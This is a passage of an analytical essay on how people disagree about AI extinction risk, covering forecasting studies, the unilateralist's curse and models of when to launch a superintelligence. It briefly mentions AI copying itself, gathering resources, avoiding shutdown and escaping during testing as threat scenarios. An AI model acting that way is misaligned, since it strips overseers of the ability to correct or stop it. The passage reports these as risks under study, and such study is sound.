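The concerned group moved only slightly, and even that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. If the two groups' final medians were two people's estimates, their plain average would be about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds would give 1.7%.

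The organisers hoped to find an event before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement between the groups. Organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues took a typical pair, one person from each group, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%. Questions about AI's effect on the economy over the next few years were even less useful.

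The typical sceptic cannot expect the answer to any single question to change their mind by much, partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

The groups differed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group put the chance of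 AI causing extinction or some other very bad outcome over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

These forecasts came from different starting points, much like the different priors that limit Aumann's theorem. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces the dispute to people's premises.

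The study shows that two months of patient discussion can leave informed people almost as far apart as before, and that people with very different estimates can want similar things. Several sceptics thought their own figures worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. The study was small, and the organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the results do not show how opinion divides among experts in general.

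In a survey carried out in late 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Ana's 2% is below that and Ben's 30% is well above it, but neither would be unusual among the researchers' answers.

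### Are Ana and Ben really peers?

The case for giving Ana and Ben equal weight depends on their being equally good judges. That is hard to check from their track records, because nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, and by the time anyone could score Ana and Ben on this question it might be too late. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on political questions that took less than two years to settle.

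Shorter-range forecasts about AI offer some evidence. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters said 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups' dates were too late, but the superforecasters missed by more, which is a reason to trust them a little less about the speed of progress. Ana may well expect faster progress than Ben does, but a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about how dangerous it is.

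One of them may also know something the other does not. Ana can see her laboratory's unpublished test results, and Ben may know of failures at another company. They should share what they know, which would also reduce the danger that the most optimistic of several builders acts on a mistake. If Ana says secret results support her 2% but refuses to let any independent expert see them, other people have little reason to lower their estimates. If she shares them and Ben stays at 30%, private information does not explain the disagreement.

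Money is a more obvious concern. Ana may become very rich if she builds the system, so she has a motive to believe that it is safe. She also has an interest in staying alive, as Nielsen pointed out about real builders, which gives her a reason to take the danger seriously, but people do sometimes persuade themselves that a profitable danger is small. Ben may have interests too, especially if he works for a rival or if his reputation rests on his warnings. *Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal *Nature* that treated talk of all-powerful AI as useful to technology companies because it attracts investment. If people can say that even warnings serve the builders, accusations about motives will not settle much. Still, an investigator who knew only that Ana would make a fortune and Ben would not should trust Ana's estimate somewhat less, though her interest doesn't show that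 she is wrong, or by how much.

Even if nobody earned anything from AI, the people building it would still tend to be optimistic, because people who think it is very likely to kill everyone rarely set up companies to build it. If a hundred equally competent people made honest estimates of the risk, some estimates would be too low and others too high, and most of the builders would come from the low end. Ana's optimism is therefore partly what we would expect from anyone in her job. But people who devote their careers to warning about AI are more likely to come from the high end, so the same doubt applies to Ben if he is one of them. An investigator could avoid some of this bias by asking informed people who neither build AI nor campaign against it.

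The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament fit that description fairly closely, and their median estimate was well below even Ana's. This gives her estimate some support, although their record on AI is mixed and most of them are not specialists. It supports her project less, because several of the sceptics who later spent two months discussing the question thought even a 1% chance was too high a risk.

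## Why acting on one's own judgement goes wrong when several people could act

So far Ana has been the only person who could build the system. Suppose four other laboratories could build it too, each run by someone as careful and well-meaning as she is. If those four people think the system is too dangerous and Ana does not, she will build it, just as one of the five neighbours cut down the tree in the shared garden.

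This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. The name comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which gives an example from Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced some. In 1859 a wealthy farmer, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England to hunt, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other farmers may have had the same idea and decided against it, but one farmer's decision was enough to introduce the rabbits.

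### How the most optimistic person ends up deciding

In a simple model, each of *N* people could carry out a project alone. The project has a true value *V*, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows *V*, so each person makes an estimate, equal to *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

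Suppose *V* is −1, so that nobody should carry out the project, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the estimates will then fall within one unit of the truth. A person goes ahead by mistake only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, they rightly hold back. But the project stays undone only if all *N* people hold back, so the chance that someone goes ahead is 1 − 0.84ᴺ. More generally, if *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that someone carries out a harmful project is

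1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

| People who could act | Chance that someone carries out the harmful project | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | +0.56 |
| 4 | 50% | +1.03 |
| 5 | 58% | +1.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +1.54 |
| 20 | 97% | +1.87 |

The people in this model all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether the project would achieve it. Their estimates are unbiased, and each person in a group of twenty judges as well as someone deciding alone. But the highest estimate determines whether the project goes ahead, and it tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer.

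The problem is worst when a project does only slightly more harm than good. With five people, a project worth −0.1 goes ahead 95% of the time, while one worth −3 goes ahead less than 1% of the time. So well-meaning people are unlikely to do something obviously disastrous by mistake. But how harmful a project must be before the harm is obvious depends on how much their estimates vary, and estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously.

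### What each person can do about it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, people who are acting for the common good, and who could each act alone, should become just reluctant enough to do so that the group can expect to go ahead neither too often nor too rarely. The principle can take three forms.

The simplest remedy is to talk before anyone acts. If the five laboratories share their test results and arguments, they may replace five estimates with a single better one. But people do not always know who else could act, and sometimes talking is itself dangerous. If scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, they could not ask every expert in the world whether to publish it without giving the secret away. People may also share everything they know and still disagree, as the forecasters did after eight weeks of debate about AI.

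People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, as careful bidders do at auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the winner is usually the one that most overestimated how much oil the field holds. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. A careful bidder asks what the field would be worth if every other company had valued it less, and bids accordingly. Similarly, Ana can ask how good her project would be if she were the only one of the five who wanted to go ahead.

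Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be in a simple case. The true values of possible projects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so some projects are good and some are bad. People's errors in estimating those values are independent and also have a standard deviation of 1. Everyone knows this, knows how many others could act, and follows the same rule. Each person should then act only if their own estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, or above 1 when four could.

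When two people could act, 0.54 is the estimate at which either has no reason to act or to refrain. Since the average project is worth nothing and estimates are unreliable, a person with that estimate should expect the true value to be about half of it, or 0.27. But her decision matters only if the other person holds back, which means that the other estimate is below 0.54. Once she allows for that, the expected value falls to zero.

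When the true value is −1, these thresholds reduce the chance of a mistake from 29% to 12% with two people, and from 50% to 9% with four. With four people, a good project with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

Ana could make a rough correction of the same kind. Suppose that competent people's estimates of the odds of disaster are typically wrong by a factor of four in either direction. (The figure is invented, and "typically" means one standard deviation.) The lowest of five estimates is then too low by a factor of about five on average (4 to the power of 1.16, the table's figure for five people). If Ana learned that hers was the lowest of the five, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 49 by five, which gives 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%. If people are typically wrong by a factor of ten, her corrected estimate is 23%.

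If Ben counts future generations as in the earlier example, his limit is 12.5%, so he would accept a 9% risk but not a 23% risk. It is hard to know which correction is right. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, because the values of real projects can seldom be put on a single scale.

The third way is to keep one's opinion but let someone else decide, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule for choosing who decides would help. If only the tallest of five people may act, the chance that someone carries out the harmful project drops from 58% to 16%, because tall people are no more likely than others to be too optimistic. A vote would be more reliable, and sometimes a law or custom already determines who decides. In 1974 American microbiologists paused some genetic research until they could agree on safety rules.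 Someone who cannot consult the others can still consider whether most of them would vote for the project, and go ahead only if so.

Deferring in this way suits disputes like Ana and Ben's because neither has to change their mind. Ana can keep believing the risk is 2% and still accept that she should not be the one to act on that estimate.

### When anyone can block a project

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one person can block a project, whoever is most pessimistic about it decides the outcome, and good projects fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he had to stay.

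The table compares three rules for a group of five, using the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five may go ahead | 58% | 99.99% |
| Any of the five may block it | 0.01% | 42% |

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can each block a resolution. Many of their vetoes serve national interests, but some may be honest mistakes about what would be best for the world. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the point to censorship. If any one of several reviewers can reject a blog post as harmful, the most worried reviewer decides whether it is published, and harmless posts may never appear.

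Suppose five officials could each permanently stop Ana, and Ben is the most worried of them. If people's odds are typically wrong by a factor of four, his odds are probably about five times too high. Correcting for this lowers his estimate from 30% to about 8%. That is below the 12.5% threshold, so he should let her build if his objection rests on the value of future generations.

The curse is therefore a reason to be suspicious of whichever side can settle the matter alone, whether that side wants to build or to object. At present several companies are trying to build a superintelligence and no individual objector can stop them, so the argument mostly counts against the builders. Under a treaty that required every country's consent before anyone could build, it would mostly count against the objectors.

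### Would rational people make this mistake?

People in the simple model ignore that others could act too. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, accepts the mathematics but shows that fully rational people would behave differently, even if they could not communicate. The reasoning comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studies juries that can convict only if everyone agrees. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others have voted guilty, so the juror should ask what it would be reasonable to believe in that case.

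Suppose three scientists have made a discovery, and publishing it is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each forms an impression that is right 75% of the time, and any one of them can publish. Suppose one scientist favours publication and expects the others to act on their impressions. Her choice matters only if the other two stay silent, which they will do only if their impressions are unfavourable. One of those impressions cancels out her favourable one, and the other leaves only a 25% chance that publishing would be good, so she should stay silent too. With 15 scientists, the same reasoning puts the odds at about 1.6 million to one against publishing being good.

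But it can't be right for everyone always to stay silent. If they did, she could learn nothing about the others' impressions from their silence, so she should trust her own and publish.

The solution is for scientists with favourable impressions to publish only some of the time. Let *n* be the number of scientists, *p* the chance that an impression is right, and *g* the chance that someone with a favourable impression publishes. The right value of *g* leaves such a person with no reason to prefer either choice, which means that

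*p*/(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *gp*)/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*))]ⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

The first part is the odds that publishing is good, judging only by the scientist's own impression. The part in square brackets is how likely another scientist is to stay silent if publishing is good, divided by how likely they are to stay silent if it is bad. Its exponent is *n* − 1, the number of other scientists. With 15 scientists who are 75% accurate, *g* is about 15%.

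If all 15 followed their impressions, at least one would publish a harmful discovery 99% of the time. Rational scientists would publish it 43% of the time, and adding more scientists hardly changes that figure. They would also fail to publish a good discovery 18% of the time. Overall, they would make the wrong choice in about 30% of cases, compared with 25% if one scientist decided for all of them and fewer than 2% if they took a majority vote. Being rational removes much of the curse, but these scientists would still do better to talk to each other or let one person decide.

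Experiments suggest that people allow for the problem in some situations and not in others. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six played a game similar to a jury trial. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many players voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, much as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

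In a 1994 auction experiment, buyers bid an average of 3.78 in a version with a winner's curse, but would have bid about 3.00 if they had allowed for the curse. In another version, the same oversight made them bid too little, 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When there was nothing to allow for, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the ideal 2.00. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* compares these bids with several theories. In both of the difficult versions, buyers missed the ideal bid by slightly more than would be expected of people who ignored the problem completely.

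*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also mentions a study of US government auctions in which companies' bids were impressively rational. But companies that bid regularly can learn from overpaying, whereas a laboratory deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence has never made that decision before and may not survive a mistake.

### Do institutions already deal with the problem?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks society often copes without anyone applying it. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects. Other researchers may have seen similar molecules and rejected them. The researcher should still pass it on, because a drug goes through many later tests for such dangers. Similarly, a market economy needs people to try ideas that almost everyone else thinks are worthless,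 even though most of those ideas will fail.

Countries also share information about costs and benefits when they negotiate over problems such as pollution. Armstrong therefore thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet against the wishes of the rest of the world, even if it could afford to.

Armstrong makes exceptions for small chances of extreme harm, for areas with weak regulation and for new technologies. Institutions mostly learn from past problems, so they are badly prepared for disasters that have not happened yet. When researchers made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, they defended their work by pointing to the usual scientific reviews, which were not designed for research that might cause a pandemic. In the 1920s, no government was able to identify the harm that leaded petrol would do. Armstrong says all three exceptions apply to future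 AI.

Ana might reply that AI can go through stages of testing, as drugs do. A drug trial works because a bad drug harms a few volunteers before it can harm millions of patients. Her reply is good if a dangerous AI system would show signs of danger while it was still weak enough to control. But if Ben is right that we would get no second chance with a superintelligence, there is no equivalent early stage, and Ana cannot count on later checks to correct her optimism.

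National laws may not be enough either. If each country decides for itself whether its laboratories may build the system, the most optimistic country decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about other projects with international effects.

### In defence of acting alone

Many admired historical figures acted against the wishes of those around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, mentions Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The post adds that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from the threat of prison to the loss of a promotion, and that a principle of conformity would slow progress even more.

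Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that nobody should. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

One reply is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Another is that Ellsberg could have imagined a larger vote, including the public, which might have supported him. People in the past may also have been too obedient, in which case the curse did some good by making it more likely that someone would act. It could do so again wherever people are still too afraid to act, but Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists today have little such fear, because they win prizes for being original.

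A commenter on the post points out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, and that this is doubtful in Ellsberg's case, because the papers exposed the conduct of some of the people who wanted them kept secret. Tubman's opponents were defending slavery. These cases show that a person may be right to defy people who are protecting their own power, but Ana would be acting against the judgement of people who share her aim and are as well informed as she is.

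Most of the dissenters also risked much less if they were wrong. If washing hands had not worked, doctors would have lost some time and could have stopped. Petrov risked a great deal, since real missiles might have been on their way, but he had only minutes to decide and could not hold a vote. Ana has time to consult people. Other commenters disagree about whether modern technology makes acting alone more dangerous. One thinks the technology's effects are increasingly global and irreversible, while another replies that every age could have said the same about its inventions, and that committees have a poor record too.

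A useful compromise, suggested in a further comment, is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group makes better decisions if its members form their own opinions and say openly when they think everyone else is wrong. Ana should therefore keep arguing that the risk is only 2%, even if nobody agrees with her, but she should not build the system if she cannot persuade the others.

### Do AI developers fit the model?

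*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer have the money and computing power to succeed. Even so, Rendall and colleagues expect developers who are trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone.

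However, developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. If half of the variation in their errors came from mistakes they all shared, the chance that at least one of five would carry out the harmful project would be about 41% instead of 58%. But shared mistakes are harder to correct. If most founders of AI companies are optimists, as seems likely, their companies will not discover this bias by comparing their assessments.

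The model also assumes that everyone else could have acted and chose not to. Ana's rivals may not know how to build a superintelligence. If she builds one first because her engineers are better, being first is only weak evidence that she is too optimistic. She should make a large correction only if other laboratories could have built the system and decided it was too dangerous.

Ana can find that out only if the laboratories talk openly. Developers do share some information, unlike the people in the model, who know only their own estimates. But Rendall and colleagues warn that competition makes developers more secretive, and the less they tell each other, the more the curse applies.

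Another assumption is that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Ana may think her system would be safer than a rival's. If she is right, a less careful laboratory's decision to reject its own system is weaker evidence against hers. But each of the five may think they are the most careful, and at most one can be right.

A statistical correction also requires a true quantity for everyone to estimate. It can help if Ana and Ben disagree about the probability of disaster, but not if they disagree about values. If Ana is unusual among builders because she cares less about future people, learning that she is unusual does not show that she has made a mistake.

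Real developers also want money and influence, and they may fear what a rival would do with a superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a result about two rivals racing to deploy a powerful system. Each would rather deploy it themselves and believes the other is less careful about safety. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more eager they are to deploy first, so the most worried developer may race the hardest.

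This differs from the original curse, which comes from honest mistakes and would disappear if everyone's estimates were accurate. The rivals might race even if they agreed about every probability, because each would want to be first. Discussing and correcting their estimates would help people avoid honest mistakes, but the rivals would need an agreement or a law that bound them all.

Some developers seem to be in that position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone and are asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once a person grasps the stakes. Developers who already think the race is too dangerous need some assurance that the others will stop if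 they do, rather than a warning that they are too optimistic.

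## Comparing the cost of building too early with the cost of waiting

If Ana's rivals all agreed to stop when she did, she would still have to decide whether stopping was worth it. Ben thinks this is an easy decision, and that she should wait for as long as they disagree. If she builds the system and he is right about the danger, everyone may die, and nobody can undo that. If she waits and turns out to be right, she can build it later, knowing more than she does now. Under this rule, his judgement would prevail by default, even if nobody could show that his estimate was better than hers.

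So far Ana has had to build the system now or never. Suppose from here on that she can also wait.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a precise version of Ben's argument. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it. People who wait can still develop the land next year, but they can't bring the wilderness back if they develop it now and later discover how much they value it. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open *option value*, or sometimes *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

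Suppose Ana's system is either safe or certain to kill everyone, and a one-year test would show which. About one person in 40 will die during that year and miss the 20 extra years, an average loss of half a year per person. If the system passes, people get an average of 59.5 years instead of 60. If it fails, Ana scraps it and they keep the 40 years they already expect. On Ben's estimate, if Ana waits for the test, people can expect 0.70 × 59.5 + 0.30 × 40, or about 53.7 years.

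| Average years of life | Ana's estimate (2%) | Ben's estimate (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 58.8 | 42.0 |
| Wait a year without testing, then build | 58.3 | 42.0 |
| Wait a year for the test, and build only if the system passes | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Even Ana should wait for this test, although she is 98% sure that the system will pass. The option value is the difference between the last two rows, which is 0.8 years on her estimate and 11.7 on Ben's. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in general as

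E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*]),

where *B* is the benefit of building later, *P* is the benefit of never building, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term, people find out the truth and then pick the better option. In the second, they have to pick whichever is better on average. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. It also does not depend on disliking risk, so Ana can't dismiss it as timidity.

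But waiting has this value only if people learn something and can still act on it. If Ana paused for a year and nobody tested anything, the delay would cause deaths and achieve nothing.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Ecologists can count the birds in a forest without cutting it down. But Ana may not be able to find out how her system behaves until she has built it. In that case, Ben should ask her to delay the release rather than all the work leading up to it. That compromise fails if the system could be stolen or could escape during testing.

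She would also learn much less from real tests. The forecasters who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk found that the answer to one of their best questions would reduce their disagreement by only about 5%. Bostrom models a series of weak tests, each of which a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails only one time in five. In one of his scenarios, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Such tests mostly identify very dangerous systems and would rarely settle whether a risk was 10% or 20%.

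### Precaution and the burden of proof

Ben may say that he should not have to calculate any of this. According to the *precautionary principle*, people should not put off precautions against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) applies the principle to artificial general intelligence and concludes that its builders should have to show that the risks are manageable. Klotz does not think this amounts to a ban.

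There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on Ana. She has the system, the test results and the engineers, so she can produce evidence much more easily than Ben can. And if Ben had to prove that the system would kill everyone, he might not have conclusive proof until it had happened.

But the principle as it stands is too vague to settle their dispute, because waiting also threatens serious and irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful system might have given some of them many more years. A rule against risking irreversible harm would forbid Ana from either building or waiting.

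A more precise rule might bar anyone from switching on a system that could kill everyone until its builder has convinced independent assessors that the chance of this is below, say, 1%. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Ana would have to wait about 7 years if her estimate is right and about 32 years if Ben's is.

If the risk is 2%, as Ana believes, waiting 7 years means that people now alive lose about 2.5 years each on average, while the chance of extinction falls by one percentage point. Even if humanity's future is worth another 100 years per person, as in Ben's earlier calculation, that reduction is worth only about one year per person, so the rule would do more harm than good. If the risk is 30%, as Ben believes, people now alive do better under the rule, with an average of 49 years instead of 42, and future generations gain as well. People who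 disagree about the risk will therefore probably disagree about the rule too.

A rule based only on extinction risk may not always favour waiting either. Other technologies could also destroy humanity, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might protect people from them. On Ana's estimate, the first year of waiting lowers the risk from 2% to 1.8%. If the other dangers have more than about a 0.2% chance of wiping out humanity in that year, and her system would have removed them, waiting makes extinction more likely. On Ben's estimate, the first year lowers the risk from 30% to 27%, so for the same to be true, the chance of extinction from other dangers would have to exceed about 4%.

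The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. If Ana had to show that the risk was below one in a million, she might never succeed, even if the system were safe, and Ben would in effect have a permanent veto.

### The case for surgery

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette goes home unharmed, but a patient with severe heart disease is in danger either way. A bypass operation might kill the patient immediately, while going without it carries a small risk of death each day that accumulates over time. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

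The earlier test of whether building raises average life expectancy works for any length of life. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without the system, *L*₁ the number they would have after a success, and *x* the chance that the system kills everyone at once. Building raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*)*L*₁ > *L*₀, or equivalently *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

With *L*₀ at 40 years, this gives the earlier limits of 33% when *L*₁ is 60 years and 97% when it is 1,400. Bostrom gets 1,400 from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk that low for good, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007). If life after a success were also ten times as good as life now, *L*₁ would count ten times over, and the limits would rise to 93% and 99.7%.

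Ana's 2% and Ben's 30% are both below all these limits, so by this measure both should build. But the measure doesn't account for how a risk is spread, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people.

It also averages over people who have very different amounts to lose. If a success adds 20 years to every life, a woman with five years left gains on average if the risk is below 80%, but a child with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22%. At Ben's 30%, the system would shorten the child's life expectancy from 70 years to 63. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, would usually favour an earlier launch.

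### How long should the patient wait?

A patient may also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a lower rate *m*₁ after a success. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate *r* as safety research advances. The launch date that gives people now alive the most years on average is

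*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, they do best to launch at once.

Waiting a year lets people launch a safer system, but about one person in 40 dies before it arrives. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and a success brings 1,400 years of life. At a 2% risk, a year's research saves only 0.2% of people from a catastrophe, while about 2.5% die waiting. At a 30% risk, it saves 3%, and nearly a third of the 2.5% who die waiting would have died in a catastrophe anyway. Under the formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 18.6%, so Ana should launch immediately and Ben should wait about four and a half years.

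If success brings only 60 years of life, Ben should wait longer, nearly 15 years, until the risk is down to 6.4%. Someone who dies waiting then misses only 20 extra years, whereas missing 1,400 is almost as bad as dying in the catastrophe. So the more a superintelligence could do for people, the less time they should spend making it safe, at least if only people now alive count.

Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts future years at 3% a year, so distant benefits count somewhat less. He assumes life after a success would be twice as good. He also includes a medium level of risk aversion, taken from studies of how people value their own health, so an extra ten years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. In his formula, *x* discounted years of good life are worth *x*¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ), with γ = 0.26. The table shows how long to wait as he adds each complication,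 if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and a success brings 1,400 years of life.

| Risk if launched today | Years of life only | With discounting | And better life | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
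| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

With all three complications, Ana should still launch at once, and Ben should wait about four years.

The results depend heavily on how fast safety research advances. In the last version of the model, the optimal wait at a 50% initial risk is 8.4 years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, but only 3.6 years if it removes half, because the risk soon becomes small. If research removes none of the risk, the optimal choice is to launch immediately, since waiting would not make the launch any safer. The longest optimal wait is 335 years, for a 99% initial risk that falls by 0.1% a year.

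This version also assumes that people could launch the system whenever they liked, that research advances steadily and that everyone now alive has the same chance of dying each year. It assumes too that a success would give everyone the longer life straight away. One reader asked Bostrom what would happen if only billionaires could afford the treatment. The average gain would then almost vanish, and so would the case for taking the risk.

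Bostrom relaxes some of these assumptions in a later version, where research advances fastest just after the system becomes available because researchers can then study the system itself. If they could remove risk at 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that, the best pause would be 1.3 years, whether the initial risk was 20% or 50%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the system quickly and then pause before releasing it fully. Ben could accept the pause but reject the fast development.

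### Which mistake costs more?

Ana and Ben do not know which of them is right, so they also need to know how bad each mistake would be. The table compares building now with waiting 15 years in the modest case, where success brings 60 years. It assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The last two columns add Ben's 100 years per person for humanity's future, multiplied by the chance that humanity survives.

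| | Living people only, risk 2% | Living people only, risk 30% | Future included, risk 2% | Future included, risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 58.8 | 42.0 | 156.8 | 112.0 |
| Wait 15 years, then build | 53.6 | 51.2 | 153.2 | 145.0 |
| Never build | 40.0 | 40.0 | 140.0 | 140.0 |

If only living people count, waiting loses about 5 years per person if Ana is right, and building now loses about 9 years per person if Ben is right. Someone unsure whom to believe should therefore prefer to wait if Ben has more than about a 36% chance of being right. If future people count too, a 10% chance that Ben is right is enough to favor waiting.

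Waiting becomes the more harmful mistake for living people if a success would bring 1,400 years. Ben's best wait is then four and a half years, which gains them 42 years each if he is right and loses them 132 if Ana is right. He would need about a 76% chance of being right to justify even that short delay on their behalf. Whether waiting is the safer mistake therefore depends on how much people would gain from a success and on whether future generations count.

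The last column also shows that, even at Ben's own estimate and with the future included, waiting 15 years and then building is better than never building. Waiting 27 years would be better still. He has a case for a permanent ban only if he expects safety research to make little progress, values the future much more highly, or thinks nobody has the right to impose such a risk.

### How a pause could go wrong

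These calculations assume people can simply choose the launch date. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. If people pause too early and the pause seems pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If they ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, everyone may ignore the next warning.

Regulation may produce paperwork instead of safety. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, and a global ban might require a policing system that governments could abuse. Research may shift to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, and countries that sign a treaty may cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Campaigning for these measures could intensify competition between governments, turn some activists violent, or provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining their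 safety researchers.

A pause could also cause a recession, and it would expose people for longer to dangers that a better system might have reduced. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge will seldom be very old or very ill, so each group may prefer to leave the launch to the next.

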